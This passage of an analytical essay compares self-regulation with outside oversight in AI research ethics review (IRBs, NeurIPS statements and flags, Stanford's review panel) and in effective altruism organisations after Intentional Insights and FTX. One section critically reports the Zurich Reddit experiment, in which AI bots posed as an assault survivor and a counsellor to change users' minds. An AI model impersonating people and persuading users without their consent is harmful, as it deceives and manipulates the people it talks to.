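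The June events are easier to interpret, because Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of an order and OpenAI attributed its limited release to a request. They show that government pressure can change when a model reaches the public. It is unclear whether this made anyone safer, because nobody has published evidence that attackers would have used Fable during the 18 days, or that they could not have done the same with other models.

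Better evidence should start to arrive in January 2027, when SB 53 begins requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it. A rising count could mean more accidents or more honest reporting, as with the employers who recorded more injuries after an inspector's visit. Researchers would learn more if someone independent also checked a sample of companies for unreported incidents.

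## Ethics review of AI research

The laws on frontier models bind a small number of companies. Thousands of AI researchers outside those companies answer mainly to universities, funders and conferences. Outside reviewers often read these researchers' project plans, and comparing the risks that each group noticed is a fairly direct test of the blind-spot claim.

### What a review board may consider

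In the United States, researchers who study people with federal money need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), usually a committee at their own university, before they collect data. The Common Rule, which requires this, grew out of a 1979 report that responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. The board checks that the risks to participants are as low as a sound design allows and reasonable given the expected benefits. Researchers need approval again if they change the plan. Boards rarely reject a study outright, but their review sets a minimum standard because someone other than the researcher can refuse approval.

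The standard protects only the people who take part in the research. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR*, under it boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Suppose a team tests a face-recognition system on 200 volunteers. The board will ask whether the volunteers consented and whether their photographs are secure, but not whether a government could use the system to track dissidents. Boards don't review most AI research at all, because many of them hold that a study of an algorithm isn't a study of people.

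The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example of what boards should ignore. One argument for the exclusion is that a board that could weigh such effects might block a study because its members disliked the likely findings. But the exclusion means that the most binding rule in the field does not cover the spillovers that critics of AI worry about. A board also cannot step in later, because it has no authority over how others use published findings, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026).

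### A required paragraph on broader impact

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried to fill this gap by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. The conference gave little guidance on what to write, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The rate was 25 per cent among theory papers, which the instructions allowed to opt out, and 1 per cent among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.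 In a separate survey of about 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statement.

Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. The imbalance may be partly a habit from grant applications. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that application forms mostly ask about public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to bring up harm.

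For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements to see which effects authors had thought of. Bias or fairness came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and work or employment in 6 per cent. These figures include mentions of benefits as well as harms.

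Nešić guessed that an AI safety researcher wouldn't think of a project's ecological footprint. In the wider field, nine in ten statements didn't mention the environment, even though the conference had asked about consequences for society. Some of the rest mentioned it only to say that their method saved energy. Many of these papers probably had a small footprint, so leaving it out wasn't always an oversight.

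Other authors identified a possible harm but gave reasons to dismiss it. One team wrote that its work was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone".

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item was whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer no, and any discussion now counted towards the page limit.

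Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) report in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that the share of papers with an impact statement fell from about 90 per cent to 33 per cent. Their search for key phrases may have missed a few discussions, but hardly enough to explain a fall of that size. Most researchers, then, stopped writing about the wider effects of their work once it was no longer required. Few statements went beyond describing harms. In a sample of 231 from 2021, 11 per cent proposed some way to reduce the harm and only 2 per cent described one already in practice.

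The current rule is much the same. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but no separate section on impact, and instructs reviewers that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. The conference does reject a paper without review if it leaves out the checklist, according to a copy of its instructions, *Paper information checklist*. The code of ethics also contains a few firm limits. For example, NeurIPS won't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If authors break the code, it can withdraw their published paper or inform their employers.

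### What reviewers did with ethics flags

Reviewers at NeurIPS can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on it. Only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. The chairs made acceptance conditional on changes for eight papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. They described the process as educational and said they didn't want to police submissions.

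Whether a paper was flagged depended largely on chance. Two of the conference's committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so a paper flagged by one committee had about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other. The ethics reviewers did not agree much better. In about 35 per cent of the cases that two of them examined, both found no ethical issue, and in another quarter they were split. A late keyword search found papers that everyone had missed, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

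Such a standard does little to make papers comparable, since an unflagged paper may be no more careful than a flagged one. It also does little to change research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced 446 papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another large AI conference, and that reappeared in public after being rejected or withdrawn. The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of them, and had mainly changed the wording in another 153. Only 76, or 17 per cent, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or the removal of details that identified people.

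Some of the flags were probably mistaken, so 17 per cent may understate how often authors responded to justified ones. If a third were unfounded, as at NeurIPS, and the authors rightly ignored those, about a quarter of the justified flags led to a change. The study also does not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that when reviewers told authors about an ethical problem, the authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. The next conference usually doesn't know about the earlier concern. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose it confidentially when they resubmit, and conferences to review ethics before researchers collect their data.

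### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried reviewing research at an earlier stage. Since 2020, applicants to one of its main AI funding programmes have had to describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explain how they will address them. After the funder picks the proposals it likes, at least two academics from a panel called the Ethics and Society Review read each one. The funder releases the money only once the review is complete.

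Early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, much as authors at NeurIPS did. The panel responded by requiring specific design decisions. One team wanted to detect stress at work and realised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel sent the proposal back, and the team eventually agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. Those explanations might influence other developers but wouldn't stop a determined employer.

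In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent of respondents said that the review had influenced their design. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, one of whom had refocused the project's main research question on privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected an effect later. One researcher said that a change might have been possible if the data hadn't already been collected, which supports the case for reviewing early.

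Bernstein and colleagues evaluated a scheme they had designed themselves, had no comparison group, and acknowledged that some people had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. They measured what researchers said about their plans but did not measure whether the scheme reduced harm. The scheme has at least lasted, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that runs the grants.

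All the respondents said they would submit to the review again, but 37 per cent of those whose proposals the panel had passed straight away would do so only if they had to. This group would probably have skipped a voluntary review, and Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives this as a reason for tying the review to funding.

### How much researchers miss

The best evidence for the blind-spot claim in AI research comes from the same 35 small projects. The panel raised at least one new ethical issue in 26 of them, although the applicants knew that a panel would read their statements. One applicant said that, to avoid embarrassment, the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology. When asked about effects on society, 14 of the 35 teams instead raised matters that an IRB already covers, such as participants' consent.

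A much larger study, *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021), covers European research in all fields. Applicants for the EU's Horizon 2020 grants had to list the ethics issues in their own proposals before experts did the same. Across 4,936 proposals, applicants identified 8,002 issues and experts identified 18,283. In the physical sciences and engineering, which include computing, experts found more than three times as many as applicants did.

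Part of this gap comes from the sample, because Buljan and colleagues left out the 42 per cent of funded proposals that raised no issue or had already dealt with it properly. Experts whose job is to find issues may also list trivial ones, and the disagreements at NeurIPS show how much the result depends on who does the review. But even if half of the additional issues were trivial, and the experts' lists included everything on the applicants' lists, applicants would still have missed about four in ten of the remaining issues.

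Applicants did relatively well on research involving people, animals and personal data, which ethics rules have long covered. They did worse on work in countries outside the EU and on the environment, health and safety. One explanation is that people learn what to look for from the rules. If so, a standard can correct the oversights its authors know about and leave others uncorrected.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

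In April 2025, the volunteer moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its members to find out whether AI could change people's minds. The researchers' bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the instructions to the AI model falsely stated that users had given informed consent. It also reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments over four months, and that the version that tailored its arguments to each user succeeded in changing minds 18 per cent of the time.

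An ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand, warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible", according to iAfrica. Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that the researchers didn't follow the committee's recommendations. They didn't have to, because the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", the university told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

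Reddit and the moderators could have stopped the experiment by banning the accounts, but neither knew about it in advance. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. Once the experiment was public, Reddit banned the accounts and sent the university formal legal demands, and the team decided not to publish its results. The university promised stricter reviews and, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future studies. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* raises the question of whether anyone would have acted if the moderators hadn't investigated.

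eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reported that the researchers knew they were breaking the forum's rules, and argued that the topic mattered so much to society that the study was necessary "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Plant had warned about this kind of rule-bending. A committee with veto power might still have let the study go ahead, since the university judged the risks to be minimal even when it warned the lead researcher. But the committee could at least have made its approval depend on telling participants more.

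### Who sets the floor and what it costs to ignore it

| Arrangement | Who sets the floor | What it covers | Cost of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review boards | Federal regulation, which local boards apply | Risks to participants, but not later uses of the findings | Researchers can't start collecting data |
| NeurIPS checklist and code of ethics | The conference | Participants, data and foreseeable harm to society | Rejection if the checklist is missing, but rarely on ethical grounds |
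| Stanford's review | A university panel and a funder | Risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries | No grant until the review is complete |
| Zurich's committee in 2025 | The university, through advice | How a study treats the people in it | None beforehand, and a formal warning after the moderators complained |

Stanford's scheme comes closest to what Nešić had in mind, because it covers harm to outsiders and can delay a project. It needed no law. Any funder whose grants researchers depend on can do the same, although its standard then applies only to the work it funds. At Stanford the funder also makes the final decision, and researchers who can find money elsewhere can avoid the panel.

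### Research inside companies

AI companies pay for their own research, so they can avoid both a funder's conditions and much of the Common Rule, which applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support. Their safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous models rather than experiments on people. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that companies and non-profits often have no formal ethics review, which makes it harder for them to study people, especially when the risks are high. A manager at one non-profit avoids this problem by funding university students, whose work a board can review.

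Journals could require an ethics review, but they routinely waive it for research by companies, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). A company can then publish an experiment that a university scientist couldn't ethically run, and independent scientists can't repeat it to check the result. NeurIPS is stricter, but it accepts an informal review by colleagues where no formal process exists. Reddit banned the bots used in the Zurich experiment and involved its lawyers, but it couldn't have acted as an independent check if it had run the experiment on its users itself.

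Companies also choose which risks to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 per cent of the corporate papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical uses, and it attributes this to commercial incentives. But the figure for academic papers was only 6 per cent, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Companies may also study these risks without publishing the results.

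A few companies go further than the law requires. Since 2013, Microsoft has had a research ethics programme that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on participants. Bernstein and colleagues call such programmes unfortunately rare. They suggest that other companies could copy Stanford by requiring an ethics review before a project gets new staff or interns. A review panel could catch risks that the project's team had missed, but it would still answer to the company.

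## Effective altruism organisations and their outside regulators

If Plant's counterclaim is right, self-policing should work best among effective altruists, who say they count everyone's good as their own. Most of the well-documented cases are failures, documented because they were serious. A handful of such cases can show how self-policing broke down and what an outside regulator did, but not how often EA organisations fail or whether other charities fail less often.

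### Intentional Insights

The movement spent much of 2016 dealing with Intentional Insights, a non-profit that promoted EA ideas through articles and social media. Jeff Kaufman, a donor to CEA, questioned the "likes" on its Facebook posts in February and raised wider concerns in August. That autumn, Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues set out detailed evidence against the organisation in *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (2016).

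The organisation had listed other EA groups as active collaborators without asking them. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, asked it in May to stop claiming support, but it was still doing so in its documents in mid-October. People it paid had praised its posts online as if they had no connection to it. It also reported that its articles on one charity's blog regularly reached more than 5,000 people, at least 12 per cent of whom donated, which would be about 600 donations per article. The charity estimated that all the articles together had brought about 3,000 visitors and two or three donations.

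Nešić expected careless competitors to have better-looking numbers, and the figure Intentional Insights gave was at least 200 times too high. Intentional Insights may have believed it, because it came from a letter by a former employee of the charity. Volunteers caught the error without a regulator. They also recorded which accusations had proved wrong, such as the suspicion that the organisation had bought fake likes directly.

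The philosopher Will MacAskill, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), wrote that documenting such behaviour took members hundreds of hours, and that they then had no real sanction to impose. CEA cut its own ties with Intentional Insights and refused it a platform at conferences. It also discussed banning the organisation's head for three months from the EA Forum, which CEA helped to run. MacAskill thought the conduct easily justified a ban, but wrote that CEA did not have the legitimacy to impose one and "unfortunately, neither does anyone else".

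In an earlier case, the founders of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, promoted it online without saying who they were, and its board demoted one of them and fined both $5,000. The board could do this because it had authority over the founders, whereas nobody else in the movement had authority over Intentional Insights.

MacAskill proposed a written set of principles and a panel that would assess serious violations and recommend responses. One commenter objected that bad actors would find loopholes in written rules, and that public disgrace would drive out people who were merely incompetent, along with their friends. The commenter added that members had probably settled many earlier problems by talking privately, and that nobody had counted those. A supporter of the panel replied that professional associations discipline their members, and that the panel would handle cases where talking privately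 had failed.

CEA dropped the idea in March 2017. Wise explained in *Advisory panel at CEA* (2017) that CEA feared overstepping its bounds and letting a few groups dominate the movement. It instead set up a four-person panel to advise on its own decisions, without a vote. The panel included Wise, a CEA employee. When a commenter doubted that such a group could offer an outside view, Wise agreed that CEA could have chosen people less connected to it.

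It would also have been awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to judge other people's honesty. In *Mistakes we’ve made*, CEA admits that in 2016 it sold conference tickets with messages it now considers dishonest, including fake deadlines and emails in the names of people who hadn't checked them. Another member of the new panel, Alexander Gordon-Brown, publicly criticised that marketing, so criticism within the movement did reach its central organisation.

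The same page describes weak management. CEA had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019, and its board gave them too little guidance. Staff at one grant programme kept poor records and sometimes promised grants verbally without fully recording them. Late payments contributed to financial or career difficulties for some recipients. CEA repeatedly promised a public assessment of these grants but never carried one out, and nobody was in a position to make it do so.

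### Warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to effective altruism organisations, founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The customers who lost money were outside effective altruism and had no say in how its organisations dealt with him.

EA charities were badly placed to detect the fraud. CEA and about a dozen other projects then belonged to Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States. EV hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (2023). At the trial, three executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried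 knew.

Some of the movement's leaders had heard other warnings. TIME reported that at least three people personally cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, citing emails and four people familiar with the conversations. A post on the EA Forum, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024), collects this and other reports:

- **2018:** Alameda's co-founders tried to force Bankman-Fried out. TIME's sources said that one of them warned MacAskill and other leaders about his honesty and business ethics. In public, MacAskill has described the complaints he heard as being about poor management and excessive risk.
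- **2018:** CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and took no action, according to one person who spoke to Semafor.
- **July 2022:** A member of a private online group for EA leaders warned that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, The New Yorker reported. A participant recalled "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill told the magazine's reporter that he didn't recall seeing the messages.

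Much of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke after FTX collapsed, when early doubts about Bankman-Fried would have seemed more significant. None of the reported warnings was about him taking customers' money. A commenter on the post asked why effective altruists should have detected a fraud before the market did, and the post's author agreed that nobody should have expected them to.

But leaders needed much less evidence to stop praising Bankman-Fried than to accuse him of a crime. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from EV's board, wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs and "instead promoted him as a good person". Nobody has measured whether that praise helped FTX win customers. If it did, the harm to those customers was an externality of the movement's fundraising, and effective altruists seem to have overlooked it even though they set out to count every effect of their actions.

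Overlapping roles made it harder to question the source of Bankman-Fried's money. Before founding Alameda, he had supplied about a tenth or more of the money that 80,000 Hours, a career advice project, had raised in its first six years. He was also a large donor to CEA, briefly its director of development, and a member of its board until 2019. In 2022 Nick Beckstead, a trustee of the British charity, ran Bankman-Fried's foundation, and MacAskill, another trustee, was an unpaid adviser to its main fund. A colleague who doubted the source of the money would have had to raise this with people who were helping to give it away.

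Zach Robinson, who became head of EV's American charity in January 2023, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that nobody regularly discussed the conflict-of-interest policy and that the board's culture didn't encourage members to ask one another to step back from a decision. Some projects were also spending money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so hard questions about the donor could have put their budgets at risk.

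### The Charity Commission's inquiry

Eight days after the bankruptcy, the British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022. It examined whether the charity's assets were at risk, whether the trustees were protecting them, and how the trustees handled conflicts of interest. The Commission used its legal powers several times to order trustees and third parties to hand over information and documents. In February 2023 the trustees reported a past safeguarding incident involving one of their former colleagues, and the Commission also examined their response to that.

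The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) sets out the findings.

| Subject | What the Commission found | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Money from FTX | Trustees quickly set it aside and obtained protection from money-laundering charges | The charity repaid about $4.2 million |
| Conflicts of interest | It was unclear when two trustees were acting for the charity and when for FTX's foundation. New trustees didn't have to declare conflicts until October 2022. There was no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money | Both trustees resigned, and the charity strengthened its policy |
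| Finances | The charity had policies but didn't follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022 | The charity strengthened its finance and legal teams |
| Safeguarding | There was one serious past incident and no wider pattern, but the complaints process needed to be clearer | The charity revised its policies, and the Commission advised further changes |

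The inquiry ended after 17 months without a penalty. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and cooperated fully. Its only corrective step was to issue formal advice in January 2024.

The Charity Commission's inquiry examined how EV's trustees had looked after the charity. Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, said in a press release (Charity Commission, 2024) that it wanted to ensure EV "had protected itself against financial or reputational damage". The inquiry did not examine whether EV's conferences or career advice did any good, or whether the movement's support for Bankman-Fried had harmed FTX's customers. It looked at safeguarding because the Commission expects charities to report serious harm to people who come into contact with them through their work, but a donor's customers are further removed from a charity than those people are.

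The inquiry also covered only part of EV. The two charities together repaid $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About 16 per cent came from the British charity. The other $22.5 million came from the American charity, which the Commission doesn't regulate.

Robinson says that none of EV's reforms were a response to the Commission's recommendations. But he also says that the Commission looks more favourably on charities that deal with problems themselves, and that EV hired Mintz partly to impress the Commission. A regulator that can demand documents may therefore change a charity's behaviour without ordering anything, though it's impossible to say how much EV would have done anyway.

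A routine inspection in 2021 could have found that new trustees didn't have to declare conflicts of interest and that the charity had no dedicated finance team. It probably would not have found the fraud at FTX. A minimum standard for charities might have led someone to ask about the donor earlier, but protecting FTX's customers was a job for financial regulators.

### Elections, associations and audits

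Plant wanted people in the movement to elect some or all of CEA's trustees. His preferred electorate was the members of Giving What We Can, whose pledge is a costly sign of commitment. Elected trustees would be accountable to their voters, and Plant expected them to ask harder questions about donors. He also argued that FTX's collapse would have done the movement far less damage if the people running the movement hadn't also worked for FTX's foundation.

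Separating these roles would have limited the damage to the movement, but FTX's customers would have lost just as much. Elections would have protected the customers only if voters had worried about Bankman-Fried, and voters who admired him could have elected trustees who also admired him. Only donors would vote, too, and the people the movement affects most would have no say.

Plant suggested a simpler measure, public meetings where people could ask CEA's chief executive questions anonymously. Ben West replied that CEA already held office hours at conferences and that usually no one came. This is weak evidence of whether people would ask questions anonymously, because those who worry about their careers may avoid asking in person.

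Plant's argument is stronger for misconduct within the movement. CEA's community health team, which handles complaints, knew from 2021 of concerns about the behaviour of a trustee of the British charity. The team told one board member but not the whole board, and CEA now considers its response inadequate. The team was trying to police someone who helped to oversee the charity that employed it. Trustees who answered to outsiders, or a complaints body outside the charity, would have removed that difficulty.

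Plant also wanted CEA to be a hub that took no side between causes. CEA's own list of mistakes supports his complaint. Its 2018 handbook gave far more space to risks from AI than to any other cause. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website left out global poverty, then the most popular cause among members. In August 2024 Robinson, by then CEA's chief executive as well, committed CEA to promoting the movement's principles above any particular cause. That is close to what Plant asked for, but CEA's trustees remain unelected and it still makes some choices between causes.

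Another proposal would turn the movement into something like a professional association, with members, rules and a disciplinary process. In the debate over MacAskill's panel, a commenter pointed to the CFA Institute, which investigates ethics violations by investment professionals, and to the Society of Actuaries, whose exams almost every American actuary takes. Such an association has power to the extent that its approval helps people get work. A charity doesn't need an EA association's approval to hire staff or raise money, so expelling Intentional Insights could not have closed it. Membership would matter much more if large donors funded only members, just as insurance makes INPO membership practically compulsory for nuclear operators.

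Better auditing is the least controversial reform. EV changed the auditor of its American charity, hired more experienced finance staff and now requires a background check on anyone who gives more than $50,000. Robinson doubts these checks would have exposed FTX. They rely mainly on public reports and past legal cases, so they can miss a fraudster nobody has caught. He thinks finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

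A charity could ask large donors for audited accounts, but a donor who dislikes the request can give to a charity that doesn't make it. The selection claim applies here too, since the careful charity loses money to a less careful one. A rule requiring charities to ask for the accounts would remove that disadvantage among the charities it covered. The rule would work better for gifts from companies than for gifts from individuals, who seldom have audited accounts.

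### The case for an independent investigation

Kagan wanted an outside investigation of the movement's mistakes with FTX, with public results. Mintz's investigation didn't meet that description. EV published only the main conclusion, that nobody at EV seemed to have known of the fraud, and said it had to withhold the details to protect confidential sources and legal privilege. Readers didn't learn who had received the earlier warnings or what those people had done about them.

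Robinson gave several reasons for not commissioning another investigation. Legal proceedings and journalists had already uncovered a lot. Anyone with something to hide would have no reason to cooperate, and those who did cooperate would want anonymity, which would make the report less convincing. It would be hard to find an investigator whom insiders trusted to understand the movement and outsiders trusted to be impartial. Mintz's work and related legal advice had already cost more than $750,000.

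These are good reasons to expect a voluntary investigation to disappoint. They also show that self-policing lacks the power to compel people to cooperate. The members who wanted to know why leaders had discounted the warnings didn't have that power, and the Charity Commission, which could compel people to produce documents, was asking about assets and trustees' duties instead.

On legal advice, EV required central approval for anything its staff or trustees said publicly about FTX. The policy kept many of the people who knew most from speaking freely for months, before EV relaxed it considerably in February 2023. Robinson isn't sure the policy was wrong, because it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but he thinks it seriously damaged members' understanding of events and their trust in leaders. Mutual criticism depends on people sharing what they know, and an organisation's lawyers have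 reason to stop them in a crisis.

The EA Forum showed signs of that damage. In January and February 2023 the number of downvotes doubled, and users told CEA in interviews that many discussions were poor. CEA moved posts about the community into a separate section, and voting returned to normal. That was a sensible way to make the forum more useful, but it also made complaints about the movement less prominent.

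### What Effective Ventures changed

Before the collapse, EV had no chief executive, although its projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million. Volunteer trustees made the main decisions, and the only in-house lawyer had arrived in July 2022. EV has since appointed a chief executive for each of its two charities and hired a legal team. Trustees now have to declare conflicts of interest when they join, every year and whenever they vote. Staff can report misconduct to more people, or anonymously.

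The membership of both boards had completely changed by October 2024. Robinson told The Washington Post that EV had reformed its governance by replacing its leaders. The 2024 forum post calls this misleading because Kagan left in protest at the lack of reform. Robinson's later, more careful account lists burnout, conflicts of interest, a misconduct claim and disagreement with the leadership as reasons trustees left.

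After the reforms, Robinson still ran both CEA and the American charity that oversaw it, which he acknowledged was not ideal. EV had searched for someone to replace him at the charity but couldn't find a candidate with enough experience and knowledge of the movement. A small movement that wants experienced insiders will often have this problem.

At the end of 2023 EV's boards decided to make every project an independent organisation, which they expected to take up to two years. On that timetable, CEA and the others would each have had their own board by about the end of 2025. One project's lawsuit or scandal no longer has to endanger the rest, and each board can watch one organisation closely. But the break-up ended EV's power to impose a common policy. Robinson expected some of the new organisations to keep EV's rules and others to revise them significantly.

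As of December 2026, no body is known to have disciplinary power over the whole movement. An organisation that behaved as Intentional Insights did could lose conference invitations, access to the forum and some donors, but critics would still have to gather the evidence in their spare time.

### Objections to a regulator for the movement

Effective altruists disagree about what counts as doing good, and Plant thinks this is why they need a market. A regulator could not rank a charity that distributes bed nets against one that studies risks from AI without taking sides on how much future people matter. It could still require both to tell donors the truth, disclose whom they pay and keep trustees with conflicts of interest out of decisions. Those rules would have covered most of what went wrong at Intentional Insights and the weaknesses that the Charity Commission found at EV. They would not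 cover the side effects of a charity's work. To regulate those, a regulator would need to know how much harm the work did and whether the benefit justified it.

A regulator could also entrench one view of the movement. MacAskill's 2016 list of bad behaviour included using the name "effective altruism" for work that EA reasoning clearly wouldn't support. A commenter replied that what such reasoning supports is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". A panel that could punish bad reasoning might have silenced people who disagreed with the 2018 handbook. In the comments on *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* (2017), somebody suggested a narrower panel that would identify only conduct that was both dishonest and harmful, and would not decide who counted as an effective altruist. This answers most of the objection, though members of the movement would still have to agree on who sits on the panel.

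The fixed costs of compliance would also burden small groups most, as they do small companies. Robinson accepts that young organisations may not need everything that EV introduced, but he found that EV paid considerably more to write its policies during a crisis than it would have paid earlier. A rule could exempt small groups, but the exemption might well have covered Intentional Insights, where volunteers did most of the work.

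Fraud is already a crime, charity trustees already have legal duties, and the Charity Commission investigated EV within weeks of FTX's bankruptcy. A second body that checked the same things would add little but cost. However, the existing law did little before November 2022, because the Commission began its inquiry only after the charity had reported itself. Inspecting large EA charities more often might therefore be more useful than adding rules.

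### A funder with a regulator's power

Large donors can already impose rules. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had about 60 per cent of the movement's purchasing power by Plant's rough estimate. A funder of that size can require a charity to appoint independent trustees, publish its mistakes or submit to an audit before it receives any money. Stanford's ethics panel also gets its power from conditions on funding.

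The threat can be strong enough to work. Suppose a charity has a budget of 100 units, of which one funder provides 60, and obeying a condition costs 15. If the funder withdraws its whole grant from anyone it catches breaking the condition, the charity does better to comply when

chance of detection × 60 ≥ 15,

which means a chance of at least 25 per cent. A funder that provides only 10 units can't enforce the same condition, because the charity would rather lose the grant than spend 15. The funder's power therefore depends on how much each charity relies on it.

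A single large funder also changes which projects go ahead. By Bostrom and colleagues' reasoning, a harmful project is much less likely to win approval from one well-meaning funder than from at least one of five, so concentrating the money in one foundation prevents many harmful projects. But in their model, that foundation has a 16 per cent chance of rejecting a good project with a value of +1. If five funders judge independently, the chance that all of them reject it is about 1 in 10,000.

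Charity and tax law limit what a foundation can spend its money on, but no regulator checks whether its grant conditions are wise or fair. A charity that thinks a condition is mistaken can't appeal to anyone, and may be reluctant to complain in public about the source of most of its income. *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of the movement posted on the EA Forum, argues that some of its beliefs and practices align suspiciously well with its donors' interests. That could happen without any pressure from donors, if charities that share the donors' views get money more easily.

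CEA could in principle have acted as a counterweight, but in early 2023 five of the seven trustees of EV's two charities were current or former employees of Open Philanthropy. Plant had no easy solution. He doubted that giving money to other people to distribute would help, because the foundation would choose those people and could stop funding them if it disliked their choices.

A limit on the share of a charity's income that may come from one donor would greatly reduce the movement's funding. If one foundation has 60 per cent of the movement's money and the limit is half, the foundation can give no more than the other donors' 40 per cent. The remaining fifth of the movement's money would go unspent or go elsewhere.

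The FTX case shows the limits of leaving regulation to funders. A funder can withhold money from a charity that breaks its rules, but the charity has no similar power over the funder. When Bankman-Fried, a funder, needed oversight, the charities that had heard warnings about him also expected his money.
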